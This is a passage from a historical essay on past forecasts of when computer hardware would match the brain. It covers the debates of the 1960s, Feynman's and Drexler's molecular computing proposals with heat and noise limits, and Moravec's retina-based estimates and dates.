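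The result is so early because it equates a transistor with a neuron. An artificial neuron of the kind Good wanted would have needed at least one adjustable connection per input, and therefore hundreds or thousands of components. His $10 price was for a whole artificial neuron, so it made some allowance for this, unlike a simple component count.

In 1973 the Lockheed Research Laboratory, working with the Stanford Research Institute, predicted that within 25 years a single-chip computer with 65K of memory would perform 20 million instructions per second and cost about a dollar. Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, an essay from a law firm, describes the forecast as part of an attempt to measure AI's effects on society while the field was still young. A forecaster would have needed only an estimate of the brain's speed in instructions per second to turn this prediction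 into a date for hardware that matched the brain.

### Experts who did not count neurons

The dates that AI researchers gave in Burck's article depended on how fast people could write better programs, not on the size of the brain or a count of switches. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. With three years left, he still stood by his prediction. Marvin Minsky of M.I.T. thought computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He said a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and might never come if they loafed.

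Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program regularly beat him, rejected the idea of building an artificial copy of the brain. He argued that scientists did not know enough about how neurons are connected, and he compared the chance of success to that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He believed that a computer can do only what people understand well enough to explain to it, and his own program had learned from experience only after he told it how.

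Good's answer to this objection was that nobody would need to know the wiring. In 1959 he had pointed out that it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. Engineers could connect the units partly at random and then train the machine with rewards and punishments, as parents train a child. He argued that a large enough random network would already contain every smaller network the machine would ever need.

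The evidence for this was thin. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, a machine in which light sensors are randomly connected to artificial neurons. The experimenter strengthens the neurons that contribute to correct answers. Good reported that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his mathematical results and had not yet properly published his experiments. Good thought it possible that, as rumoured, a perceptron could tell squares from circles, since after enough examples any new square would cover nearly the same area as one the machine had already seen. By 1964, according to Burck, the perceptron had for years been improving with practice at recognising letters and numbers, which is evidence of learning but still far from general intelligence.

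Small machines could not have settled the argument. Good suspected that no artificial brain would be really useful until it came close to a critical size, after which very good machines would follow quickly. If he was right, a small network's failures were poor evidence against a large one. His colleague R. A. Fairthorne warned him that experiments on networks with too few components could be very misleading, and this applies equally to successful experiments. Good's theory was therefore hard to test before someone had spent most of the money needed to build a large network.

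Other critics thought the comparison used the wrong unit. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* reported that by 1965 most scientists agreed that people had overstated the likeness between computers and brains. Bloch, an engineer at the computer maker Honeywell, conceded a crude similarity but put the machine at about the level of an amoeba. An amoeba is a single cell with no neurons, so Bloch, unlike McCulloch with his flatworm, cannot have been counting relays.

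The same article suggests that each neuron is itself like a computer, which would make sense of his comparison. Matching a brain would then take ten billion computers, but this only postpones the hardware date. Going from one computer to ten billion takes 33 doublings, so a forecast starting in 1965 would give 1998 at one year per doubling, or 2031 at two. Samuel's objection is more serious for a forecaster, because better chips would not reveal how the brain's neurons are connected. Time noted that scientists had traced few of the major connections and might never trace them.

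The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that better programs would be enough either. He told Fortune that human thought develops as a person grows up, is tied to feelings, and serves many motives at once. He knew of no program with any of these features. Another researcher replied that perhaps nobody would want them, since a computer's great merit was to think accurately without irrelevant emotions. Neisser's argument is stronger against a machine that behaves like a person than against the one Good described, which only had to be better than people at intellectual work.

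John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of M.I.T. disagreed about almost everything, according to Burck, yet they jointly compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent. The pioneers had tested their axes on twigs and seen nothing that would make the crossing impossible, but they did not know how wide the continent was.

### What 1978 brought

Circuits had become smaller and cheaper faster than the early enthusiasts hoped. According to an article reprinted in Creative Computing (1977), even the most optimistic computing forecasters of 1950 were probably unprepared for how far circuits shrank. Intel's 8086 processor, introduced in 1978, had about 29,000 transistors, more than the number of switching elements in the ENIAC.

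The most powerful computers still fell well short of Good's assumptions. The Cray-1, a supercomputer first delivered in 1976, ran at 80 million cycles per second, less than a tenth of the billion he had thought certain by about 1980. Personal computers reached a billion in 2000. The Cray-1 had about 200,000 logic gates, circuits that each carry out one logical operation, or one for every 50,000 of the brain's supposed ten billion neurons. The gap is much smaller if every bit of memory counts as a switching element, since the machine could hold 8 megabytes, or 67 million bits, which is a 150th of ten billion. But it was close to the opposite of ultraparallel, because its single processor used only a tiny fraction of those bits at any moment.

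No machine had come close to Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine. In Britain, the government had become less willing to fund AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's progress in a 1973 report. Good had also described more modest machines, in case intelligence had a ceiling. These were partly in use by 1978, when librarians were searching large databases over telephone lines.

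In 1968 the Scottish chess player David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, and won three games, drew one and lost one. Simon's deadline for a computer world champion had passed eleven years earlier, and the program still lost to an International Master, one rank below grandmaster.

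## 1959–1992: what switches the size of molecules were expected to do

A forecaster could use Moore's trend to work out how fast components were multiplying, but not how small they could get. The size limit matters for any forecast of 20 or 30 doublings, because the trend might end before a machine has as many switches as a brain. Between 1959 and 1992, a few scientists argued that a switch could be about the size of a molecule. If they were right, a machine smaller than a brain could hold far more switches than any estimate of the brain required, and the harder problems would be heat, wiring and manufacture.

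### A computer the size of the Pentagon

In *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a 1959 talk to the American Physical Society, the physicist Richard Feynman compared his brain with the computers of the time. He could recognise a man's face at once, from different distances and in changing light, which no machine could do. He thought this was because his brain had far more elements. He expected that computers with millions of times as many elements as existing ones would be able to make judgments, such as using their own experience to choose a method of calculation.

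He said that such a computer, built with the components of 1959, might have to be the size of the Pentagon. There might not be enough germanium in the world for its transistors, and it would need the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge public power company, to run it. It would also be slow, because signals crossing it could not travel faster than light.

Feynman did not show his calculations, but von Neumann's figures for transistors give similar results. Ten billion transistors at 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each would fill between 100,000 and a million cubic metres, compared with about two million for the Pentagon. At a tenth of a watt each, they would draw a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Light takes about a microsecond to travel 300 metres, roughly the length of one of the Pentagon's outer walls. Von Neumann estimated that a transistor of the time took about as long to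 switch.

Feynman wanted wires 10 or 100 atoms thick, which is about 2.5 to 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and circuits a few thousand angstroms, or a few hundred nanometres, across. If each circuit filled a cube 300 nanometres on a side, ten billion circuits would fit into about a quarter of a cubic millimetre.

Memory could be even denser. Feynman allowed a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms for each bit, and noted that DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. He estimated that all the world's books contained 10^15 bits, which at about 100 atoms per bit would fit into a speck of dust a two-hundredth of an inch wide. By coincidence, 10^15 bits is also the highest estimate of the brain's storage Turing had reported.

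He saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent any of this, but he was less sure how to do it. He suggested evaporating layers of metals and insulators onto a surface until they formed a block full of components. He also suggested, for amusement, using remote-controlled hands to build hands a quarter of their size, which would then build still smaller ones. He warned that electrical resistance would become a serious problem in very small circuits, although superconductors might help.

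Feynman gave no date for a brain-like computer and did not discuss who would program it. His claim about physics was well supported, since living cells already stored information at the density he described. He had less support for his claim that more elements would give computers new abilities. He said that people who had studied the logic of computers agreed, but nobody had a machine large enough to test the claim.

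### The Air Force's "molecular electronics"

When Feynman gave his talk, the US Air Force was already funding work called molecular electronics, though its components were much larger than molecules. The idea came from Arthur von Hippel, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had proposed "molecular engineering" in 1956. Engineers then made circuits by soldering separate parts together. Von Hippel wanted them to design a single solid block whose internal structure would perform the function of a whole circuit.

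EEJournal's *The Semiconductor Company from Another World* describes how the manufacturer Westinghouse took up the idea. An early plan included a block that would convert 110 volts of alternating current to 9 volts of direct current using the Seebeck effect, in which a temperature difference produces a voltage. In February 1959 the company proposed growing a continuous ribbon of germanium at 6 to 12 inches a minute and forming devices along it with almost no rejects. That April the Air Force awarded it a development contract, worth $1.6 million according to EEJournal and $2 million according to Electronics World's *Molecular Electronics* (1960).

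Molecular electronics was attractive because it left fewer parts to connect. Popular Electronics' *Molecular Electronics* (1960) compared a transistor circuit that had about a dozen components and 35 soldered connections with an equivalent block that needed two parts and four connections. Westinghouse demonstrated a preamplifier the size of a match head, and Electronics World reported claims that the new equipment was up to a thousand times smaller than the old.

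Westinghouse showed the Air Force eight devices in January 1960, but only a cooler for infrared detectors followed the original proposal. Most of the others used a method that a young engineer, John Husher, had worked out in his lunch breaks. He had blasted a large transistor with walnut shells to carve it into islands, and realised that he could turn the islands into different components and join them with gold wire. In effect he had made an early integrated circuit, the kind of chip whose components Moore would later count.

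A computer that Westinghouse announced in 1961 shows how far this programme was from Feynman's proposal. According to Electronic Design's *Molecular Digital Computer In Design At Westinghouse* (1961), its basic unit was about three quarters of an inch square and a sixty-fourth of an inch thick, and contained four or more silicon blocks. Four blocks per unit works out to about 28 per cubic centimetre, compared with the ten million neurons that von Neumann had estimated in the same volume.

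The engineer Sack (2016) recalls in *Microelectronics, from Westinghouse to General Instrument to Zilog* that Westinghouse hired Harry Knowles from Motorola in 1962 to build up a Molecular Electronics Division near Baltimore. Within a year or so, the division was preparing silicon wafers for the same kind of integrated circuits that other companies made. EEJournal reports that it kept the name "Molecular Electronics" for a while because the Air Force liked it. *The long history of molecular electronics* attributes the failure of the molecular electronics programme to the difficulty of turning a futuristic vision into a series of accountable steps that could compete with silicon.

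### A molecule that passes current one way

Arieh Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner of New York University made the first detailed proposal for a component made of one molecule in *Molecular rectifiers* (1974). A rectifier lets current flow easily in one direction and resists it in the other. Their molecule had a donor at one end, which gives up electrons easily, and an acceptor at the other, which takes them up easily. Electrons could cross the short bridge between them only by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets a particle pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over.

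Suppose the molecule sits between two metal electrodes, and a voltage pushes electrons towards the acceptor end. An electron moves from the nearby electrode onto the acceptor, and the donor loses one to the electrode on its own side. The acceptor's extra electron then tunnels across the bridge to replace the one the donor lost, which happens readily because it lowers the molecule's energy. The molecule is then in its original state, and one electron has crossed from one electrode to the other.

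If the voltage is reversed, the electrodes must add an electron to the donor and remove one from the acceptor. Both steps take much more energy, so little current flows at a modest voltage.

Aviram and Ratner only calculated this behavior. According to Metzger's *All about (N-hexadecylquinolin-4-ium-1-yl)methylidenetricyanoquinodimethanide, a unimolecular rectifier of electrical current* (1999), their device would have been 2 to 3 nanometres thick, but nobody ever synthesized the molecule. The energy levels of such molecules do not easily match those of metals. It is also hard to lay down a single layer of molecules without defects or reliably attach large metal electrodes to it. Chemists needed about 20 years to confirm a slightly modified version of the mechanism in a different molecule.

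Even a perfect molecular rectifier would not be enough to build a computer. Rectifiers wired together can perform "and" and "or", but not "not", and McCulloch and Pitts's networks needed all three. A rectifier also has no gain, so it cannot make a signal stronger. Each stage loses some of the signal, and after a few stages a 1 is hard to tell from a 0. In a vacuum tube or a transistor, a weak signal controls a strong current from a separate supply, so each stage can restore what the previous one lost.

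Forrest Carter, a chemist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tried to supply the missing parts by designing molecular wires, switches and logic elements. *An Overview of the First Half-Century of Molecular Electronics* calls his work, which began in the early 1970s, remarkably visionary. Metzger credits the three conferences Carter organised in the early 1980s with stirring wider interest in the field.

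One of Carter's ideas used a chain of carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds. A kink in this pattern, called a soliton, can travel along the chain, and wherever it passes, the single and double bonds change places. If a group of atoms attached to the chain works only when a double bond is in a certain position, a passing soliton will turn it on or off. Such a switch could be a few nanometres long, but it was only a design on paper. Carter still needed a way to start a soliton, detect the result and connect one switch to the next. Neither IBM in the 1970s nor the Naval Research Laboratory in the 1980s made molecular electronics a mainstream technology. *The long history of molecular electronics* attributes this to a lack of organisational support for the field's champions.

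### Drexler's sliding rods

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) started from living cells instead of electronic components. K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, observed that chipmakers handle atoms in bulk, so the graininess of matter causes more irregularities as parts shrink. Cells, by contrast, assemble their machinery from individual molecules. He proposed that engineers learn to design proteins, use them as machines that position reactive molecules precisely, and thereby build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials.

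For computing, he thought it highly likely that a cube a tenth of a micron on a side, containing about 10^8 atoms, could store a bit or perform a logical operation while passing bits to its neighbours. That gives at least 10^15 active elements per cubic centimetre, as many as Carlsmith's highest synapse count for the whole brain. He was less precise about speed, giving a plausible range from a millionth of a second, the time a fast enzyme takes to complete a reaction, to 10^-16 seconds, the time an electron takes to cross the space between two atoms.

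Drexler anticipated the objection that organisms would already use such machines if they were possible. By the same reasoning, he replied, neurons must carry signals faster than wires do, and the wheel must be useless. Evolution can reach only what it can build in small steps. This is a good answer to the claim that molecular machines are impossible, but it is not evidence that anyone can build them. For that he relied on analogy with the parts of cells, such as the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail. In 1988 he cited the first successful design of a compact protein from scratch as confirmation that engineers could do the design work. That protein was a very stable bundle of four coils, far simpler than a computer.

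In 1981 he mentioned, as a crude option, a molecular version of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer. He later developed this into "rod logic", in which the position of a sliding rod represents a bit. When one rod slides forward, a knob on it moves into the path of a knob on a second rod that crosses it, so the second rod cannot move when the machine's clock next pulls on it. The second rod therefore moves only if the first has not, which is the logical operation "not". If several rods cross the second rod's path, any one of them can block it, and designers can build all other logic from such arrangements. The system also has gain, because the knob only has to block the second rod, while the clock mechanism supplies the force to move it.

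Rods carry signals at the speed of sound, which even in diamond is roughly 17,000 times slower than light. The delay is still small because the signals travel such short distances. A push takes about six trillionths of a second to travel 100 nanometres through diamond.

Drexler worked out the details in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), an MIT thesis supervised by Marvin Minsky, and in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). A review by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, lists the book's main claims. The table compares them with Drexler's 1981 figures.

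| Drexler's estimates | 1981 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume per element | 1,000,000 cubic nanometres, including communication | about 10 cubic nanometres for a logic gate alone |
| Elements per cubic centimetre | at least 10^15 | 10^20, if gates filled all the space |
| Switching time | 10^-16 to 10^-6 seconds | about 10^-10 seconds |
| Energy per switching | no figure | less than 10^-21 joules |

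A working computer needs much more than gates. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a later book that adopts rod logic, estimates that the smallest mechanical computer would occupy about 400,000 cubic nanometres, including a kilobyte of memory and all its supports. The whole computer would fit inside the cube that Drexler allowed for a single element in 1981. His first estimate was therefore cautious compared with his later design, though nobody had built either one.

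Drexler made his best-known comparison with the brain in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. He imagined an artificial engineer in a block of sapphire about the size of a coffee mug, thinking a million times as fast as a person. Every ten seconds it would do as much work as a human engineer does in a year. It would draw 15 million watts, and a pipe of water would carry away the heat. That works out to 15 watts for thinking at human speed, close to what a real brain uses, so he was not counting on better energy efficiency than the brain's.

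Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) gives an efficiency of 10^16 instructions per second per watt, so a tenth of a watt would be enough for 10^15 instructions per second, very roughly Carlsmith's figure for a brain. The book also describes compact systems that perform 10^21 instructions per second, a million times as many. At that efficiency they would use 100,000 watts, which is also the rate at which Drexler thought engineers could remove heat from a cubic centimetre.

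### Heat in a cubic centimetre

If each molecular switch, with its share of the wiring, occupied a cube 10 nanometres on a side, a cubic centimetre would fit a million switches along each edge, or 10^18 in total. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so there would be at least 1,000 switches for every synapse, in about a thousandth of the brain's volume.

If the number of components in one device had kept doubling every two years from the 65,000 that Moore expected in 1975, it would reach 10^18 in about 2063. At one doubling a year, it would have reached that number in 2019. Molecular switches gave forecasters, including Kurzweil, a reason to believe that the trend could continue that far, but did not change these dates.

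Heat is the main difficulty. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is always a 0, so the memory has fewer possible states than it had. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow that reduction without an increase in disorder somewhere else, and the increase takes the form of heat. The minimum is

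k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, and it is known as the Landauer bound.

If every switch in the cubic centimetre erases a bit a billion times a second at the bound, the heat is

10^18 switches × 10^9 erasures per second × 2.87 × 10^-21 joules = 2.87 × 10^6 watts

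A cube giving off nearly 3 million watts would have to shed about 75 times as much heat per square centimetre of surface as the Sun does. Drexler's proposed cooling could remove only about a thirtieth of that heat. If the cube ran on the brain's 20 watts, each switch could erase a bit only about 7,000 times a second.

Even at 7,000 erasures a second each, 10^18 switches would together perform 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, seven million times Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^15 synaptic events a second. Imitating a synaptic event probably takes many erasures, but if it takes 10,000, the cube still does the work of 700 brains. The Landauer bound therefore prevents running all the switches at full speed, but still allows a very small machine to match a brain.

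Real switches used far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Multiplying von Neumann's power figures by his switching times gives about 10^-7 joules per action for a 1950s transistor, some 35 trillion times the minimum, and 10^-11 joules for a neuron. If molecular switches were only as efficient as neurons, a cubic centimetre of them running on 20 watts could perform 2 × 10^12 actions a second, or about one action per switch every six days. Making switches smaller was therefore useful only if the energy per action also fell greatly.

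### Computing without erasing

Drexler's figure of less than 10^-21 joules per switching operation is below the Landauer bound. It could still be correct, because the bound applies only to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures.

An ordinary "and" gate discards information. When its output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli described one with three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the "and" of the other two. Running the gate again on its outputs restores the original bits.

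A long calculation with such gates leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would release as much heat as before. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. His machine runs the calculation and keeps all the intermediate results. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its blank starting state and leaves only the original input and the answer.

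Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for the intermediate results. A machine that works continuously, as a brain does, must also eventually erase old inputs to make room for new ones. But the erased bits may be a small fraction of those it handles, so the bound no longer determines how much energy each switching operation must dissipate.

The remaining heat comes from friction or electrical resistance. In a machine of this kind, the energy lost per operation falls roughly in proportion to the speed, so running more slowly reduces the heat. If 10^20 of Drexler's gates were packed solid and each switched every 10^-10 seconds, losing 10^-21 joules each time, they would give off a billion watts, 10,000 times what he could remove. Leaving all but one gate in 10,000 idle would cut the heat to 100,000 watts and allow 10^26 operations a second. Running every gate at a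 hundredth of full speed would produce the same heat, because each operation would also lose a hundredth of the energy, but the machine would perform 10^28 operations a second, a hundred times as many.

According to the calculation, a machine would do better with a huge number of slow parts, the arrangement von Neumann saw in the brain. Like the brain, such a machine would be efficient only at parallel work.

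### Wiring, faults and thermal noise

The figure of 10^18 switches also depends on being able to connect them. The surface of a one-centimetre cube has room for only about 6 × 10^12 contacts spaced 10 nanometres apart, or one for every 170,000 switches. Most switches therefore have to receive power and signals through other parts of the block.

Drexler's 1981 design deals with this by having each cell pass bits to its neighbours, which is partly why he made the cells a thousand times larger than the 10-nanometre cube. A message crossing the whole block would pass through 100,000 cells. At a billion steps a second, that takes a tenth of a millisecond, less than von Neumann thought a pulse needs to cross one synapse. The design's weakness is that if each element has to reach thousands of distant ones, as a neuron does, most cells will spend their time forwarding other cells' messages.

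With so many parts, some would inevitably be faulty. Drexler noted that some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10^11 units, which he considered accurate enough for complex devices. If machines placed atoms equally well, a cell of 10^8 atoms would contain a misplaced atom about one time in a thousand. If every misplaced atom ruined its cell, a cubic centimetre would contain 10^12 bad cells. Von Neumann's remedy, a majority vote among three copies, would still leave about a billion groups in which two of the three had failed. Builders would also have to test parts before assembly, as Drexler suggested, or route signals around known faults. He thought radiation would also damage such small elements, so he called for a lot of redundancy, which reduces the promised density.

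Thermal noise, the constant jostling of atoms at ordinary temperatures, can also flip a switch by accident if the energy barrier between its two states is too low. The chance that a jolt overcomes a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(-E/kT). In a block with 10^27 switchings a second, keeping accidental flips to about one a second therefore takes a barrier of about 62 kT, or 90 times the Landauer bound. If every switching wasted that much energy, the block would produce about 260 million watts of heat. On 20 watts, each switch could act only about 78 times a second. Unlike a conventional machine, a reversible one can in principle recover most of this energy.

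Noise also shakes mechanical parts out of position. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a proposed robotic arm for placing atoms, about 100 nanometres long with roughly 100 moving parts, that would be shaken in this way. According to the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, designers respond by making parts as stiff as possible. The typical displacement is the square root of the ratio of kT to the stiffness. A part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. With a hundredth of that stiffness, it jitters by about 0.2 nanometres, nearly an atom's width. Proteins are comparatively floppy, so Drexler did not want to stop at them, and his computer therefore depended on a second generation of machines that nobody knew how to make.

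Scientists who later reviewed his proposals did not settle whether they would work. According to Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations in its report, but held that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency of such manufacturing. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy suspected that the Society was criticising an older version of the idea.

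Open Philanthropy also asked five people familiar with the subject when atomically precise manufacturing might be advanced enough to change society significantly. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

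## 1976–1998: Moravec's estimates from the retina

While molecular switches were still designs on paper, Hans Moravec calculated how soon ordinary chips would match the brain. As a graduate student at Stanford University's AI laboratory, he was trying to use a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a version of his argument written for the science-fiction magazine Analog, he reported that his program needed several minutes for every picture. Testing a change took hours, and some promising ideas would have made each test take days or weeks. He concluded that the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow, and he tried to work out by how much.

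### A factor of a million

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared the PDP-10 with human vision and then with the whole brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending the brain a million-point picture ten times a second. He assumed that the visual cortex processes the picture in successive layers, each applying one simple operation, such as picking out edges. He took the cortex to be a thousand times as thick as one such layer. That makes a thousand operations per picture, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for a single operation on a picture of that size, even with carefully hand-written code:

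10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

The computer was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this to a round 100,000 because a general-purpose computer could skip operations that were unnecessary for a picture. The thousand layers are the weakest part of the estimate, because the human cortex is only 2 to 3 millimetres thick. Each layer would be thinner than a neuron's cell body, unless he meant to add together the depths of many visual areas.

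For the whole brain, Moravec needed a measure that applied to both neurons and computers, and he chose one based on the number of states a device could move to next. If N next states are equally likely, each step yields log2(N) bits, and dividing by the time per step gives bits per second. A display that counts 1, 2, 3 scores zero because an observer always knows what comes next.

He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second:

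40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^-3 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

The PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions in a millionth of a second, using one of 2^4 registers (fast storage slots in the processor) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 27 bits per step, or 2.7 × 10^7 bits per second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, so Moravec lowered the figure to 8.5 × 10^6, then raised it to up to 10^7 to include data from disks. He calculated that the brain was four million times as powerful as the PDP-10, but gave the figure as about a million.

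This calculation assumes that neurons are constantly active. If a neuron fires once a second on average, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, it conveys at most about 11 bits a second by the same measure, instead of 1,000. Even with 86 billion neurons, the brain's total then falls to about 10^12 bits per second, and the gap falls to a factor of about 100,000.

Moravec also counted individual neurons in the brain but whole instructions in the computer. He pointed out that a processor with 100,000 switching devices, each changing state in a ten-millionth of a second, could process 10^12 bits per second if engineers could rewire it for every task. His estimate for the brain was only 40 times higher. A general-purpose computer gives up most of what its parts could do in return for being easy to reprogram. By his figures, some new logic gates were also already as energy-efficient as neurons,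 while the PDP-10 as a whole was ten billion times less efficient than the brain.

### A brain for a million dollars

Moravec used falling prices to estimate a date. A transistor cost $100 in 1951 and about a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Allowing for gains in speed and reliability, he found that prices had fallen tenfold every five years, or halved every 18 months. He expected them to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because manufacturers were about to put cheap processors into stoves, washing machines and cars. In the five years after that, he expected the usual tenfold fall.

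Moravec started with the LSI-11, a small processor that sold for under $500 in large quantities. He judged that with another $500 of memory it would be somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million such machines would match a brain and cost $1 billion. After a thousandfold fall in prices, the same power would cost $1 million, which put the date for brain-equivalent hardware at about 1986.

A roomful of separate computers would be of little use, so he also designed a network that let every processor send messages to any other. The network's cost per processor grew only with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so he thought that even with a million processors, the network would cost no more than the processors themselves. He admitted that his plans for programming the machine were sketchy.

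The 1978 version used the hardware date to forecast AI. If software kept pace, machines that could think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. Moravec thought software should keep pace because large computers make programming easier. He predicted that after another 15 years such a machine would cost as much as a pocket calculator. His usual rate, a tenfold fall in cost every five years, would only reduce $1 million to $1,000 in that time, and a simple calculator cost $5 in 1976. He expected cheap robot labour to help lower the price further.

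Moravec's forecast for 1986 failed partly because prices fell more slowly than he expected. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, so he was assuming one a year. At one every two years, they would have taken until 1996. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he gave doubling times of two years up to 1980, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s, which would put the tenth doubling in 1991.

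But his starting price was also wrong. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the PDP-10 at just under 1 MIPS and said that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990, almost exactly what he had thought it cost in 1976. Working back from 1990 with his doubling times gives about $400,000 for 1 MIPS in 1976, close to the half million dollars a new PDP-10 had cost. The LSI-11 must have been much slower than he supposed, or a complete machine must have cost much more than its parts, and probably both were true.

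If we start instead from the 1990 price of $1 million for 1,000 MIPS, ten yearly doublings give a million MIPS for the same price in 2000. A real machine suggests a slightly later date. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured over ten million MIPS, or a million MIPS for about $600,000. The hardware he had expected in 1986 thus reached his price roughly 15 years late.

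### From the retina to the whole brain

In 2004 Moravec remembered basing his first forecast on an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars, although the 1976 essay gives a price of $1 million. He recalled that by the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, but thought an effort like the weapons laboratories' could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he redid the calculation for cheaper machines in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

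Moravec's new method started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, whose job scientists understood. Its cells detect edges and movement by comparing light at neighbouring points and successive moments, and the retina sends this information to the brain. Researchers had written programs that do the same for robots, so he could estimate how much computing the retina's job requires without deciding what a single neuron computes.

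He estimated that the retina checks a million points for edges or motion about ten times a second, and that an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each check:

1,000,000 points × 10 times per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

In *Mind Children*, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 to get 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* compares the retina with a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the day. The copy kept by the arts festival Ars Electronica puts the whole brain at 10,000 Crays. He expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030.

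For the 1998 paper, Moravec scaled by volume. He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, was about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so doing its work should take 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is only 1,000 instructions per second each, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

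Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

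In the paper, Moravec expects cheap machines with this much power in the 2020s. A personal computer in 1997 had a little over 100 MIPS, so the gap was about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Doubling every year would close it in 2017, and doubling every 18 months would close it in 2027.

Moravec disagreed with engineers who thought progress would stop before then. He noted that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were about 3 micrometers across, experts had warned that heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of light would soon prevent further shrinking. Manufacturers solved those problems, often with methods that laboratories had developed years earlier. He expected existing techniques to last another decade, followed by devices that use the wave-like behavior of electrons. He thought molecular switches would matter eventually, but humanlike robots would probably arrive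 without them.

### The price of the machine

The 1998 date also depends on Moravec's choice of a $1,000 machine. He estimated that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of the brain and would pass it within a decade. But he argued that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

Grace (2015) found this threshold hard to understand. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker worth $50 an hour should be worth around $1 million if it runs day and night. Allowing that price instead of $1,000 brings the hardware date forward by ten doublings, or a bit over a decade at the pace she assumed. Her argument is convincing for a finished AI system whose abilities buyers can see, but less so for research, where the buyer must pay for the computer before knowing whether anyone can write the software.

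The estimates changed as follows, with the whole brain in operations per second:

| Forecast | Brain estimate | Machine | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | 10^12 | $1 million | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s, as recalled in 2004 | 10^12 | supercomputer | about 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 article | 10^14 | personal computer | 2029 to 2039 |
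| 2008 update | 10^14 | personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

Between 1976 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, which added 6.6 doublings to his forecast. He also lowered the price of the machine he had in mind a thousandfold, which added ten. Waiting for a cheaper machine therefore delayed the forecast date more than the larger brain estimate did.

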